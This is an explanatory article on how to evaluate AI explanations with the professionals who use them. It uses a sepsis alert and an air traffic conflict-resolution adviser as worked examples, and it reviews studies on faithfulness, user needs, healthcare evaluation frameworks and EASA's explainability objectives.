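# Evaluating AI explanations with the professionals who use them in healthcare, aviation and other safety-critical work

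## What does it mean to evaluate an AI explanation with its users?

Explainable AI (XAI) methods give people reasons for a model's output or describe how the model works. People need these methods because many accurate models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. Developers can instead build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. More often, they keep the complex model and use a separate method to generate an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation.

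In a hospital, control centre or cockpit, the end user of an AI explanation is a professional who has a decision to make. User-centred evaluation tests an explanation by what its end users understand from it and what they decide and do with it. An explanation can fail this test even if it is mathematically sound and its readers like it.

### Two systems and six kinds of explanation

A clinician who receives a sepsis alert on a hospital ward has good reason to ask what it is based on, because many of these alerts are false. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. The alert software computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record every few minutes and notifies staff when the score crosses a threshold. The records company Epic Systems counted 731 hospitals running the second version of its Epic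 Sepsis Model in August 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved a tool from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *FDA approves AI sepsis tool that detects infection hours earlier than doctors* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the Epic model at four US health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged hospital encounters turned out to be sepsis.

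A hypothetical conflict-resolution adviser helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. It detects conflicts, which are predicted breaches of that distance, and proposes a clearance for each one. A clearance is an instruction to a crew, such as to turn ten degrees right or stop climbing at a lower level. The controller can issue, amend or ignore the clearance, and has other traffic to watch at the same time.

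Designers could attach several kinds of explanation to either system. Feature importance gives each input a number for how much it changed the output. The best-known technique, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses a formula from game theory to average the change in the output when an input is added to the others, over every order in which the inputs could be added. A heat map similarly colours the regions of an image that mattered most. A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A rule, as in Anchors, states a condition under which the output almost always stays the same, whatever the other inputs are. Other designs retrieve similar past cases or have a language model write a rationale.

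| Kind of explanation | Sepsis alert | Conflict-resolution adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Fast breathing, fast pulse and low albumin raised the score most | Closing speed and crossing angle weighed most in the choice of a turn |
| Heat map | Shading over part of a chest X-ray, if the model reads images | Shading over the airspace that most affected the proposal |
| Counterfactual | At 18 breaths a minute instead of 28, the score would have stayed below the threshold | With the other aircraft 1,000 feet lower, the adviser would have proposed no turn |
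| Rule | With high lactate and low blood pressure, the score is almost always high | With two aircraft converging at one level, the adviser almost always proposes a turn |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier patients with similar records, and how many developed sepsis | Earlier encounters with the same geometry, and the clearances controllers gave |
| Language-model rationale | A paragraph on why this patient may have sepsis | Two sentences on why a turn is safer than a climb |

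The feature-importance entry for sepsis is based on a real display in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*. The display shows the ten most relevant measurements for a patient with a risk score of 76.2%, each sized by its relevance, with breathing rate, pulse and plasma albumin at the top.

These formats suit different questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys research that sorts explanations by whether the user is asking why, why not, or what if. The research also separates local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which cover the whole model. Clinicians ask for both kinds. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one physician wanted to know whether a deterioration alert was based on one previous note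 or three, while another wanted to see what was "making the score change" for the patient at hand.

The formats also don't suit everyone equally. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals a SHAP chart, counterfactuals and an Anchors rule for the same heart-failure patient. Most preferred the chart and found the rule superficial. They valued the counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, but acting on one can be risky. Slowing an infected patient's breathing to 18 breaths a minute, for example, would lower the score without treating the infection.

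### Output, faithfulness and use

When a professional makes a bad decision using an AI output that came with an explanation, there are three possible causes. The output may be wrong. The explanation may misrepresent what drove the output, which is a failure of faithfulness. Or the user may misread the explanation, ignore it, or take it as a reason to stop checking.

Each of these failures can occur without the others. A false sepsis alert can come with a faithful explanation. Explanations are most useful in this case, because a nurse who sees that the score rests on a mistyped temperature can dismiss the alert at once. A correct alert can come with an invented reason, or with a faithful one that the reader doesn't act on because they have no time or don't know what to do next.

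Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. The Epic model shows why the two can differ. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the first version on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The researchers calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, so 50% would be no better than a coin toss. The figure was 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and the researchers inferred that it was picking up the clinicians' own suspicion from the tests and treatments they had already ordered.

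Suppose a hospital asks a language model to write a rationale for each alert from such a system. For one patient, the model cites fast breathing, a raised white-cell count and falling blood pressure. All three are true of the patient, and any doctor would accept them as reasons to suspect sepsis. If the score actually jumped because someone had ordered antibiotics, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful, and it omits the one fact that would lead the doctor to discount the alert.

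Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain that a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce similar text, but nothing ensures that this text reflects the computation it is supposed to explain. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Language models may produce such explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings rewards explanations people find convincing, whether or not they are accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

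A faithful rationale might instead read, "Main contributors: antibiotics ordered 14:10, blood culture ordered 14:05." This is accurate, short and easy to read, but useless to the doctor who placed both orders, because it only reflects her own suspicion. The same line would be valuable to the committee deciding whether to keep the software, so an explanation's usefulness depends on who is reading it and what they have to decide.

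Epic's second version seems largely free of this fault. Wong and colleagues measured it by the same kind of comparison, and its figures across the four health systems were 82% to 92%. These fell only to 80% to 90% when they counted only the scores that came before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But more than 100 organisations were still running the original version in August 2025.

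Earlier warnings are not always useful either. *Tempo* (2025) describes a hospital sepsis tool that mostly found patients staff were already monitoring or treating. When its developers rebuilt it to predict sepsis before onset, clinicians liked it less, likely because the patients looked stable when the alert arrived and there was no agreed action to take in response, problems that a more faithful explanation would not have fixed.

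### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification of ways to test an explanation. The classification has three levels, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

Functionally grounded evaluation measures a stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as the number of inputs it mentions, without involving people. Most tests of faithfulness are of this kind, including those that delete the highlighted inputs and check whether the output changes. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they can rule out an explanation that does not track the model, but they cannot show that anyone understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation,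 though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people, often members of the public, on a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to differ. Researchers can afford large samples, so this level suits general questions, such as which format people understand fastest under time pressure. It does not show what an expert will do with the explanation at work.

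In application-grounded evaluation, domain professionals perform their real task, such as diagnosing patients or separating air traffic, or a close simulation of it. The evaluator checks whether the explanation helps them catch more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped with the same task. For the sepsis alert, the human explanation might be a colleague's note at handover.

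This last level gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive, the samples are usually small, and a result from one ward may not carry over to the next. It also does not establish faithfulness. An inaccurate explanation could improve clinicians' decisions just by making them pause and reread the chart. Evaluators therefore need the cheaper tests as well.

In safety-critical work, tests without the intended users are not enough. The line about antibiotics and blood cultures would pass a functionally grounded test because it is brief and faithful. It would probably pass a human-grounded test too, since a volunteer who reads that a doctor has ordered antibiotics and a blood culture will correctly guess that the model's score is high. The defect appears only when the reader is the doctor who placed the orders and already knows about them. Similarly, students at a desk might easily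 follow the adviser's list of conflicting aircraft, while a working controller already knows about every aircraft on it and wants to know why the adviser chose a turn over a climb. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect both the user's expertise and the time available to change what a good explanation looks like. A shopping site can release an explanation and learn from its failures, but on a ward or in a control centre such failures are the harm that evaluation is meant to prevent.

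Not every safety-critical system needs explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim say aircraft collision avoidance does not, because it computes its output without human intervention and people have come to trust it through long study and use. The conflict-resolution adviser is different because a controller has to judge each of its proposals.

Recruiting professionals is also not enough to reach the third level. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the interface of a real sepsis tool, with data from real patients. The participants read the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the interface that included them. This is good evidence that clinicians can read the explanations, but the main outcomes were correct reading and self-reported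 understanding, so the study leaves open whether anyone would treat a patient differently, or better. Haas and colleagues planned an application-grounded evaluation but conducted interviews instead, because their prototype was not yet in use.

### How rarely anyone asks the users

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read those papers and found that in 128 of them, or 0.7% of the total, the researchers had tested their method with people.

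The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues concede that the criteria are imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. They left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common, and checked only 25 of the classifier's answers by hand, agreeing with 88% of them. An older survey of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five had evaluated with users. In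 medicine, Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, 11% of which drew on feedback from health professionals. For the parts of the field that these surveys cover, between a tenth and a fifth is a fairer estimate than 0.7%.

Those figures include any test with people, however weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with such a test, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. Many of the evaluations did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

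Testing explanations with users also appears to be rare for AI systems already used with patients. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI that interprets images at the bedside, in clinics or in mobile units, covering about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. Fifteen of the studies did not mention explainability, and three used explanation methods only during development. Two showed explanations to the people using the system: heat maps for radiologists screening for tuberculosis in India, and boxes with confidence scores for health workers looking for parasitic worms in Madagascar. None tested whether users understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them. Most of the studies set out to measure diagnostic accuracy, which partly explains the omission. But the tuberculosis study covered 25,598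 people and still collected no evidence on whether the heat maps helped the radiologist reading the scans.

Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found that 64 of 75 studies of prediction models for intensive-care sepsis reported some form of explainability. Only three studies had evaluated a model prospectively, on patients as they came in, and few evaluated one within clinical workflow.

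This is partly because clinicians' and controllers' time is expensive. Uncertainty about method also seems to matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 12% had run a user study, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share had trouble explaining results to end users, which Moshkovitz and colleagues attributed to developers producing explanations without first deciding who they were for.

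## How do evaluators find out what professionals need explained?

Evaluators can't judge an explanation until they know who will read it and what that person has to decide. To find out, they map the decision and its time limit, list the errors the reader has to catch, watch professionals work, interview them about realistic cases and test mock-ups. They then write a needs statement that specifies who needs what information for which decision, precisely enough that a later test could prove it wrong.

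Many projects design explanations before finding out what professionals need. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, point out that air traffic researchers often build the interface they think controllers (ATCOs) want and involve the controllers only in the final validation, which may be too late.

### The decision and the errors

After a sepsis alert, a nurse decides whether to examine the patient now or finish another task first, and a doctor decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. They need different information and have different amounts of time to read it. In air traffic control, the time available depends on how early the system detects a conflict. One controller told Fennedy and colleagues that an explanation should be available at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert.

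The list of errors matters because an explanation can only help people catch mistakes that it reveals. On the ward, these errors might include a mistyped temperature, a score that reflects the staff's own orders, and a fast pulse with another cause, such as pain after surgery. A list of the inputs that most affected the score could expose the first two but not the third, since the pulse really is fast and did raise the score. No explanation can help with some errors, because they produce no alert to explain. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of Epic's second version, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases produced no alert for the other 40%.

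People other than ward staff might also want reasons for an alert. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, distinguish six usage contexts, or purposes for which people seek explanations. They asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 people with investing experience, recruited online, to rate how much 12 qualities of an explanation would matter in each context, though only the specialists rated the model improvement context. The table applies the six contexts to the sepsis alert and lists the qualities with the highest ratings.

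| Usage context | A question about the sepsis alert | Qualities rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Developer: why does the score jump when someone orders antibiotics? | Faithful to the model, consistent across similar cases |
| Capability assessment | New nurse: for which patients does the alert work badly? | Easy to understand, open about the model's uncertainty and the explanation's own limits |
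| Decision support | Ward doctor: should I treat this patient now? | Open about uncertainty and limits, faithful |
| Adapting control | Ward manager: what would change if we raised the threshold? | Open about limits and uncertainty, faithful |
| Domain learning | Researcher: which early signs of sepsis have we overlooked? | Consistent, faithful, easy to understand |
| Model auditing | Safety committee: did the software contribute to this death? | Faithful, above everything else |

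The purpose made a large difference to some ratings. Completeness, for example, averaged 4.3 out of 5 for auditing but 3.3 for decision support. The specialists considered five types of application, from medical diagnosis to loan decisions, and their ratings did not differ significantly between them.

The six contexts are more useful to an evaluator than the ratings, because the investors were rating an investment tool, not a safety-critical one, and Liao and colleagues warn that people's opinions may not match their behaviour. XAI specialists cannot simply stand in for users either. For decision support, the specialists ranked interactivity first and the investors ranked it seventh, although one ranking from such small samples is weak evidence.

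Evaluators rarely choose what to measure based on the context in which an explanation is used. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier attempt to base guidelines on usage contexts. They write that most papers still concentrate on understanding, trust and performance.

### What the reader already knows

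Two people facing the same decision can need different explanations. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes users by three types of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. A person can have each type about machine learning, about the domain (such as medicine or air traffic), and about the wider setting in which they encounter the system.

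An experienced ward nurse, for example, may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but years of practice with monitors that give false alarms, and clear memories of patients who deteriorated quickly. She already knows that alarms can be wrong, but she may need help understanding what a risk score of 70% means. Suresh and colleagues object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert partly because it would hide such differences. They also object to sorting people by role, because doctors and patients can both count as "end users" of the same tool.

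The interviews by Haas and colleagues show that an explanation's usefulness depends on what the reader already knows. Most participants found an Anchors rule based on just two laboratory values superficial. "I already knew that," said one. But others thought the same rule would suit a doctor outside the specialty or a letter to a general practitioner.

Controllers' needs also change as they gain experience. All eight controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study said explanations had been very important in their training. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues compared experienced controllers with students in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), but they caution that expertise is a continuum and depends on the kind of traffic as well as years of work. A controller in a busy tower may need simpler visual cues than one who handles aircraft en route.

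### Watching, interviewing and testing mock-ups

Evaluators need to watch the work as well as ask about it, because skilled people struggle to describe what they do by habit. One air traffic controller said that after a certain point it is "very difficult to go back and explain it from a beginner's perspective", and compared it to explaining how to walk. Controllers also described how instructors pause a simulation, point at the radar screen and talk, since written instructions would take too long. An evaluator who sits in on such a session can see what a good explanation looks like in that job. Evaluators can also ask people to think aloud while they watch a system work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a controller doing this remarked that an aircraft the software had flagged "was never really relevant traffic".

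Interviews are more informative when they focus on a specific case, especially one where the professional and the system disagree. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a patient who looked well but had a high risk score. They then asked how the clinicians would check the warning and what they currently do when an alert surprises them.

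The ten clinicians in the study by Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted to know which features of the patient had driven the prediction, how certain the model was, and how the patient's condition had changed over time. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history, and would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. They liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not under the time pressure of intensive or emergency care. They saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. All ten already knew about clinical machine-learning tools, so the study may have missed the needs of people new to them.

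Haas and colleagues used a real case and a working mock-up to show 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist the SHAP chart, the counterfactuals and the rule in varying order. For each format, the interviewers asked what was missing, whether it guided them on how to act, and whether it revealed any limits of the model. Twelve participants ranked the chart first, but some still wanted normal ranges and trends, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. Eight wanted to combine formats, for instance by showing the chart by default and keeping the counterfactuals one click away.

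Before the interviews, two physicians checked that the case and its explanations were clinically plausible. Ten participants said the chart matched their own reasoning. The study therefore provides good evidence about which format clinicians find readable, but little about what they need when the model is wrong.

Mock-ups also reveal misunderstandings that people would not report. Even after a short introduction, six of the 15 participants at first mistook the three counterfactual scenarios for one patient's results over time. Twelve said the counterfactuals helped them understand the prediction, including at least three of the six who had misread them. One cardiologist warned that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might prompt an inappropriate transfusion.

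Mock-ups can be made on paper. In *CHERIE*, Fouad, Hakobyan and colleagues asked 30 people, including clinicians, AI scientists and interface specialists, to use pens, paper and sticky notes to redesign a tool for reading chest X-rays. The exercise revealed a strong preference for seeing the original X-ray before the AI's diagnosis, to avoid bias. A study that only compared styles of heat map would have missed this preference, which concerns timing rather than appearance.

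### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy and colleagues asked whether air traffic controllers wanted an explanation at all. In sessions of two to three and a half hours, eight licensed controllers from four countries imagined managing a busy sector at peak traffic. In this scenario, an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers took the controllers through 11 goals they might have, adapted from a general framework for end users. For each goal, the controllers said whether they would accept the advice, whether they needed an explanation and, if so, what kind.

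All eight wanted an explanation for writing a report, and seven wanted one for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one for learning from the system, and six for understanding why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Seven did not need an explanation when they agreed with the advice. Five also thought explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system. One of these five reasoned that people who distrust a system will be sceptical of its explanations too.

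Cartocci and colleagues cite this study as finding that explanations are particularly valuable when controllers have to document a decision or disagree with the system. They are right about documentation, but the evidence on disagreement is weaker, since only half of the controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed. One said there was mostly no need for a reason after rejecting the advice, while another said an explanation could completely change the decision. Several controllers wanted to choose for themselves whether to see an explanation, and one suggested a "Why?" button to bring up a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen.

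A button would suit these preferences. But a controller who has made the same mistake as the system will agree with its advice and see no reason to press the button, even though an explanation might have exposed the error.

### Whose needs count

The controllers wanted explanations most for the goals they ranked lowest, which were reports and conversations with supervisors. One called these "more suited for managers". They ranked safety highest, but with only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Still, an organisation that decided what to build by counting requests would build a reporting tool.

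In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) studied 15 people in managerial roles who might use an AI planning and scheduling tool. The participants sorted 15 features by whether they would help explainability, hinder it or make no difference. Twelve said help sections would help, and twelve said the same of error messages with guidance. Most thought technical jargon would hinder it. These preferences are largely about good software design rather than the reasons behind a particular output.

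Morandini and colleagues report that managers gave transparency of algorithms the highest priority. But the managers ranked only the features they had already classed as helpful, and eight of the 15 had called transparency neutral, so those eight didn't rank it. The managers' answers also don't show what the staff who would have to carry out the schedule need explained.

Investigators need a faithful and complete record that isn't written to protect anyone, which may conflict with what end users want. Two of the controllers liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me".

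One response is to divide the requirements by audience, as Fouad and colleagues do with four groups: developers, domain experts such as radiologists, decision-makers such as clinicians, and a wider audience that includes nurses and patients. Grouping nurses with patients would be a mistake for the sepsis alert, because a nurse may be the first to act on it.

It makes more sense to design the live display for whoever has to act on the output in the time available, and to give managers and investigators a fuller record afterwards. The controllers wanted a similar split for themselves, with a few keywords during live traffic and more detail when reviewing it later. Both versions have to be faithful to how the system produced its output, even if readers would prefer something else.

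### Writing a needs statement

Professionals' accounts of what they need are hypotheses, because they are often predicting how they would react to a system they have never used. They can also like an explanation that makes some of their decisions worse. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who were shown heat maps were more accurate overall but overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

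A needs statement has to be specific enough to expose such problems. "Clinicians need transparent explanations they can trust" is not, because almost any result would be consistent with it. A statement for the sepsis alert might read:

> A nurse on a general ward who receives a sepsis alert has two minutes to decide whether to examine the patient now, call a doctor or dismiss the alert. The nurse needs to recognise false alerts caused by a wrong or outdated measurement, orders staff have already placed, or a condition already on record. The display should show the three inputs that raised the score most, with the time, normal range and recent trend of each measurement, and mark staff orders separately. Within two minutes, nurses who see this display should dismiss more of these false alerts than nurses who see only the score, without dismissing more true ones.

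The two minutes and the three inputs are examples, and a hospital would set its own figures after watching the work. In interviews, clinicians asked for the trends and normal ranges. The last sentence makes the statement testable by comparing the explanation with an AI-only condition, in which nurses see the model's output but no explanation.

If the results show that nurses catch the wrong measurements but still act on scores that reflect a doctor's orders, the designers should make the orders more prominent. If nurses catch every error but take five minutes, the display is too long for the job. If they dismiss as many false alerts when they see only the score, then even if they asked for the explanation, they didn't need it for this decision.

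## Which criteria should explanations meet in healthcare and in aviation?

A needs statement covers one display and one decision. Evaluators can check it against a more general list of criteria, in case the people they interviewed overlooked something. These lists are very different in healthcare and aviation. Healthcare researchers have catalogued what earlier user studies measured, while an aviation regulator has set out what it expects developers to achieve.

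### What healthcare studies measure

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues built their framework from 82 studies in which people assessed explanations of health-related AI. They included only studies with a working model and computer-generated explanations, which excluded early tests where a person plays the part of the AI. They classified every question and measurement by what it captured rather than by the study's label for it. For example, a question about whether users could follow a chart would count as a measure of understanding, even if the study had labelled it "trust".

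The result is a catalogue of properties in seven groups. Some describe the user or the patient's case, which an evaluator must take as given, and others describe what the user perceives, feels and does.

| Group | Examples of properties | A question about the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | Experience in the field, attitude towards AI | Has the nurse worked on this ward for ten years or ten days? |
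| Situational characteristics | Difficulty of the case | Does the patient have another illness that looks like sepsis? |
| Objective system aspects | The model's performance and certainty | How often is the score right for patients like this one? |
| Explanation aspects | Correctness (faithfulness to the model), completeness, size | Do the measurements on display really account for the score? |
| Subjective system aspects | Mental effort, relevance to the task, whether the information was expected | Are these the measurements the nurse would have looked at? |
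| User experience | Understanding, trust, confidence, satisfaction | Can the nurse say why the score rose? |
| Interaction | Performance, speed, reliance | Does the nurse make the right decision, and how quickly? |

Several of the distinctions are useful in safety-critical work. Information can be incorrect, such as a wrong albumin value, or merely unexpected, such as a correct albumin value when the nurse was thinking about temperature. Understanding includes both knowing what influenced a prediction and knowing how the model behaves. In one of the studies, experts could pick out the major and minor influences on a prediction but did not understand the model's behaviour. A nurse might similarly read that a fast pulse raised the score without realising that the model also raises the score for a fast pulse after surgery.

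Of the 82 studies, 33 measured understanding, 30 trust, 22 confidence, 11 satisfaction and only two reliance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that evaluation in healthcare differs from what general frameworks recommend. They argue that satisfaction matters less than understanding and trust, and that clinicians' confidence in their own decisions matters more than those frameworks suggest. They also want evaluators to take account of the user's experience and attitude towards AI, and of the difficulty of the case. They suggest that few studies measured reliance because most tested a prototype once, whereas people come to rely on a system through repeated use, and because nobody has settled who is responsible when a clinician follows an AI recommendation.

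The argument about experience rests on mixed results. In one study, the most experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and the least experienced did worse with them, while another found no significant difference between groups. The argument about satisfaction is weaker because it rests on how often researchers measured satisfaction, which could reflect habit as easily as importance. The ranking also depends on who does the classifying. Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, reviewed 42 studies with medical professionals and found that usefulness, joint human-AI performance and clinical relevance dominated.

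The figure for reliance is low partly because the term is defined unusually, as the user's willingness to hand control to the machine. Some studies that claimed to measure reliance had recorded how much people changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reclassified these under "explanation power", the capacity of the reasons given to make a user accept the prediction. A persuasive explanation of a wrong output would score well on explanation power.

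No criterion in the catalogue distinguishes following correct advice (appropriate reliance) from following incorrect advice (over-reliance). Performance comes closest, but a single accuracy figure can hide over-reliance, as it would have in the heat-map experiment with radiologists that Haas and colleagues cite. Anyone using the framework for a safety-critical system should add appropriate reliance as a criterion.

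Faithfulness was also rarely evaluated, with one study measuring it and 25 looking at whether an explanation contained what users expected. This gap is less worrying because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues want researchers to check a method's mathematical properties before any user study. But a researcher who skips that check could end up measuring how much clinicians like a false account of the model.

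### Choosing what to measure

Nobody could measure all these properties at once. The purely quantitative studies covered about four each, and those that combined questionnaires with interviews or other qualitative methods covered almost seven. To help evaluators choose, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues arrange the decisions in four layers, each depending on the ones before it.

The first layer, domain context, consists of the medical field, the users, their task and the data. For the sepsis alert, these are general wards, nurses and doctors, deciding whom to examine, and records that change by the hour. The AI context adds the model and why people want an explanation. Explanation design covers whether the explanation describes one output or the whole model, its type and format, and whether users can interact with it. The last layer, evaluation design, covers the kind of study, the properties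 evaluated and the measurements used.

If a hospital does not yet know how well the sepsis model performs on its own patients, it should assess or audit the model before it studies whether explanations improve decisions. Otherwise it might refine the display of a score that it later stops using.

Within the evaluation layer there are five steps:

1. Select the relevant properties, starting from the purpose of the explanation. For a decision at the bedside, these might include understanding, performance, speed and mental effort.
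2. Find out which of them have suitable measurements. Where none exists, evaluators must develop and validate one, or explore the property in interviews.
3. Identify what they can measure without asking users for their views. Software can test faithfulness, and a log can record how long a nurse takes.
4. Rank the remaining properties and fit them into the time that users have. A nurse with five minutes to spare cannot answer 20 questions.
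5. Check the selection against the aims of the study, and change the study's design if the two no longer match.

For the first step, it helps to know how properties affect one another. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 85 such relations in 34 of the papers. Information that users expected was linked to trust, confidence and usefulness, among other things. If trust rises, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the new display is better or just closer to what nurses already believed.

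The steps produce a list of properties but no thresholds for them. A hospital would know to measure understanding, for example, but not how much understanding is enough to put the display into use. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether the guidelines work in practice.

### The Clinical XAI Guidelines

Jin and colleagues wrote a shorter and more prescriptive list, the Clinical XAI Guidelines. According to Babakov and colleagues, its five criteria are understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness (another word for faithfulness), informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Clinicians should be able to follow the explanation, it should be relevant to their reasoning, and the computer should produce it quickly enough to be useful.

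*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) applies the usual standard of plausibility to pneumonia. Under this standard, a heat map should highlight the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see the disease, and more plausibility is always better. Informative plausibility is more demanding, because it requires explanations to look right when the model is right and wrong when it is wrong. A heat map centred on the patient's shoulder would then give the radiologist reason to discount the diagnosis. If a method produces sensible-looking maps for correct and incorrect diagnoses alike, its maps are plausible but don't help the radiologist spot errors.

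*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), a companion to the guidelines, tested 16 heat-map methods on models that combine several types of scan. All 16 failed on both the truthfulness and informative plausibility criteria. The researchers scored each heat map by how well it prioritised the clinically important scans and located the right features in them. On synthetic data the scores were low and unstable, which was one sign that the maps did not reflect the model's decision process. On real brain-tumour scans, a heat map's match with clinical knowledge did not indicate whether the model's decision was good.

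The test was functionally grounded, because it used a computed score in place of clinicians' judgement, and it covered only images. It does not show that a list of measurements beside a sepsis score would fail in the same way. However, the researchers' advice to establish faithfulness before looking at plausibility still applies to such a list, because doctors tend to assume that an explanation is entirely faithful.

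More recent ratings do not suggest that users find heat maps very helpful. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heat maps 2.73 on average for understandability, lower than no explanation (3.24) or a simple box around the suspicious area (3.67). About 42% strongly disagreed that heat maps made diagnosis faster. These are opinions rather than measured times, but radiologists may not be pleased if their hospital adds heat maps.

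### What the European regulator asks for

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance for organisations seeking approval for a system. EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for explanations given to end users, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers, and treats the needs of developers and investigators separately. It gives operational explainability five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover these attributes and what users should know when a system leaves its operating limits.

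| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for the conflict-resolution adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10, need | Work out what explanation each task-related output needs | A proposed turn needs a reason, while a map of current positions may not |
| EXP-11, clarity | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | The controller cannot mistake which of two aircraft should turn |
| EXP-12, relevance | Let users judge whether the output is appropriate | The display shows why a turn is better than a climb |
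| EXP-13, level of detail | Match the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the trust given to the system | Keywords in live traffic, full sentences in training |
| EXP-14, customisation | Where the system allows customisation, let users adjust the detail | An experienced controller chooses the short version |
| EXP-15, timing | Define when the explanation becomes available | The reason arrives with the proposal, before the controller speaks to the crew |
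| EXP-16, on request | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail | A "Why?" button |
| EXP-17, validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid | The stated reason is the one that produced the proposal |
| EXP-18, procedures | Train users to respond when monitoring shows that conditions are outside the limits or confidence is low | Controllers know when to stop using the adviser |
| EXP-19, warnings | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | A message that the radar data have degraded |

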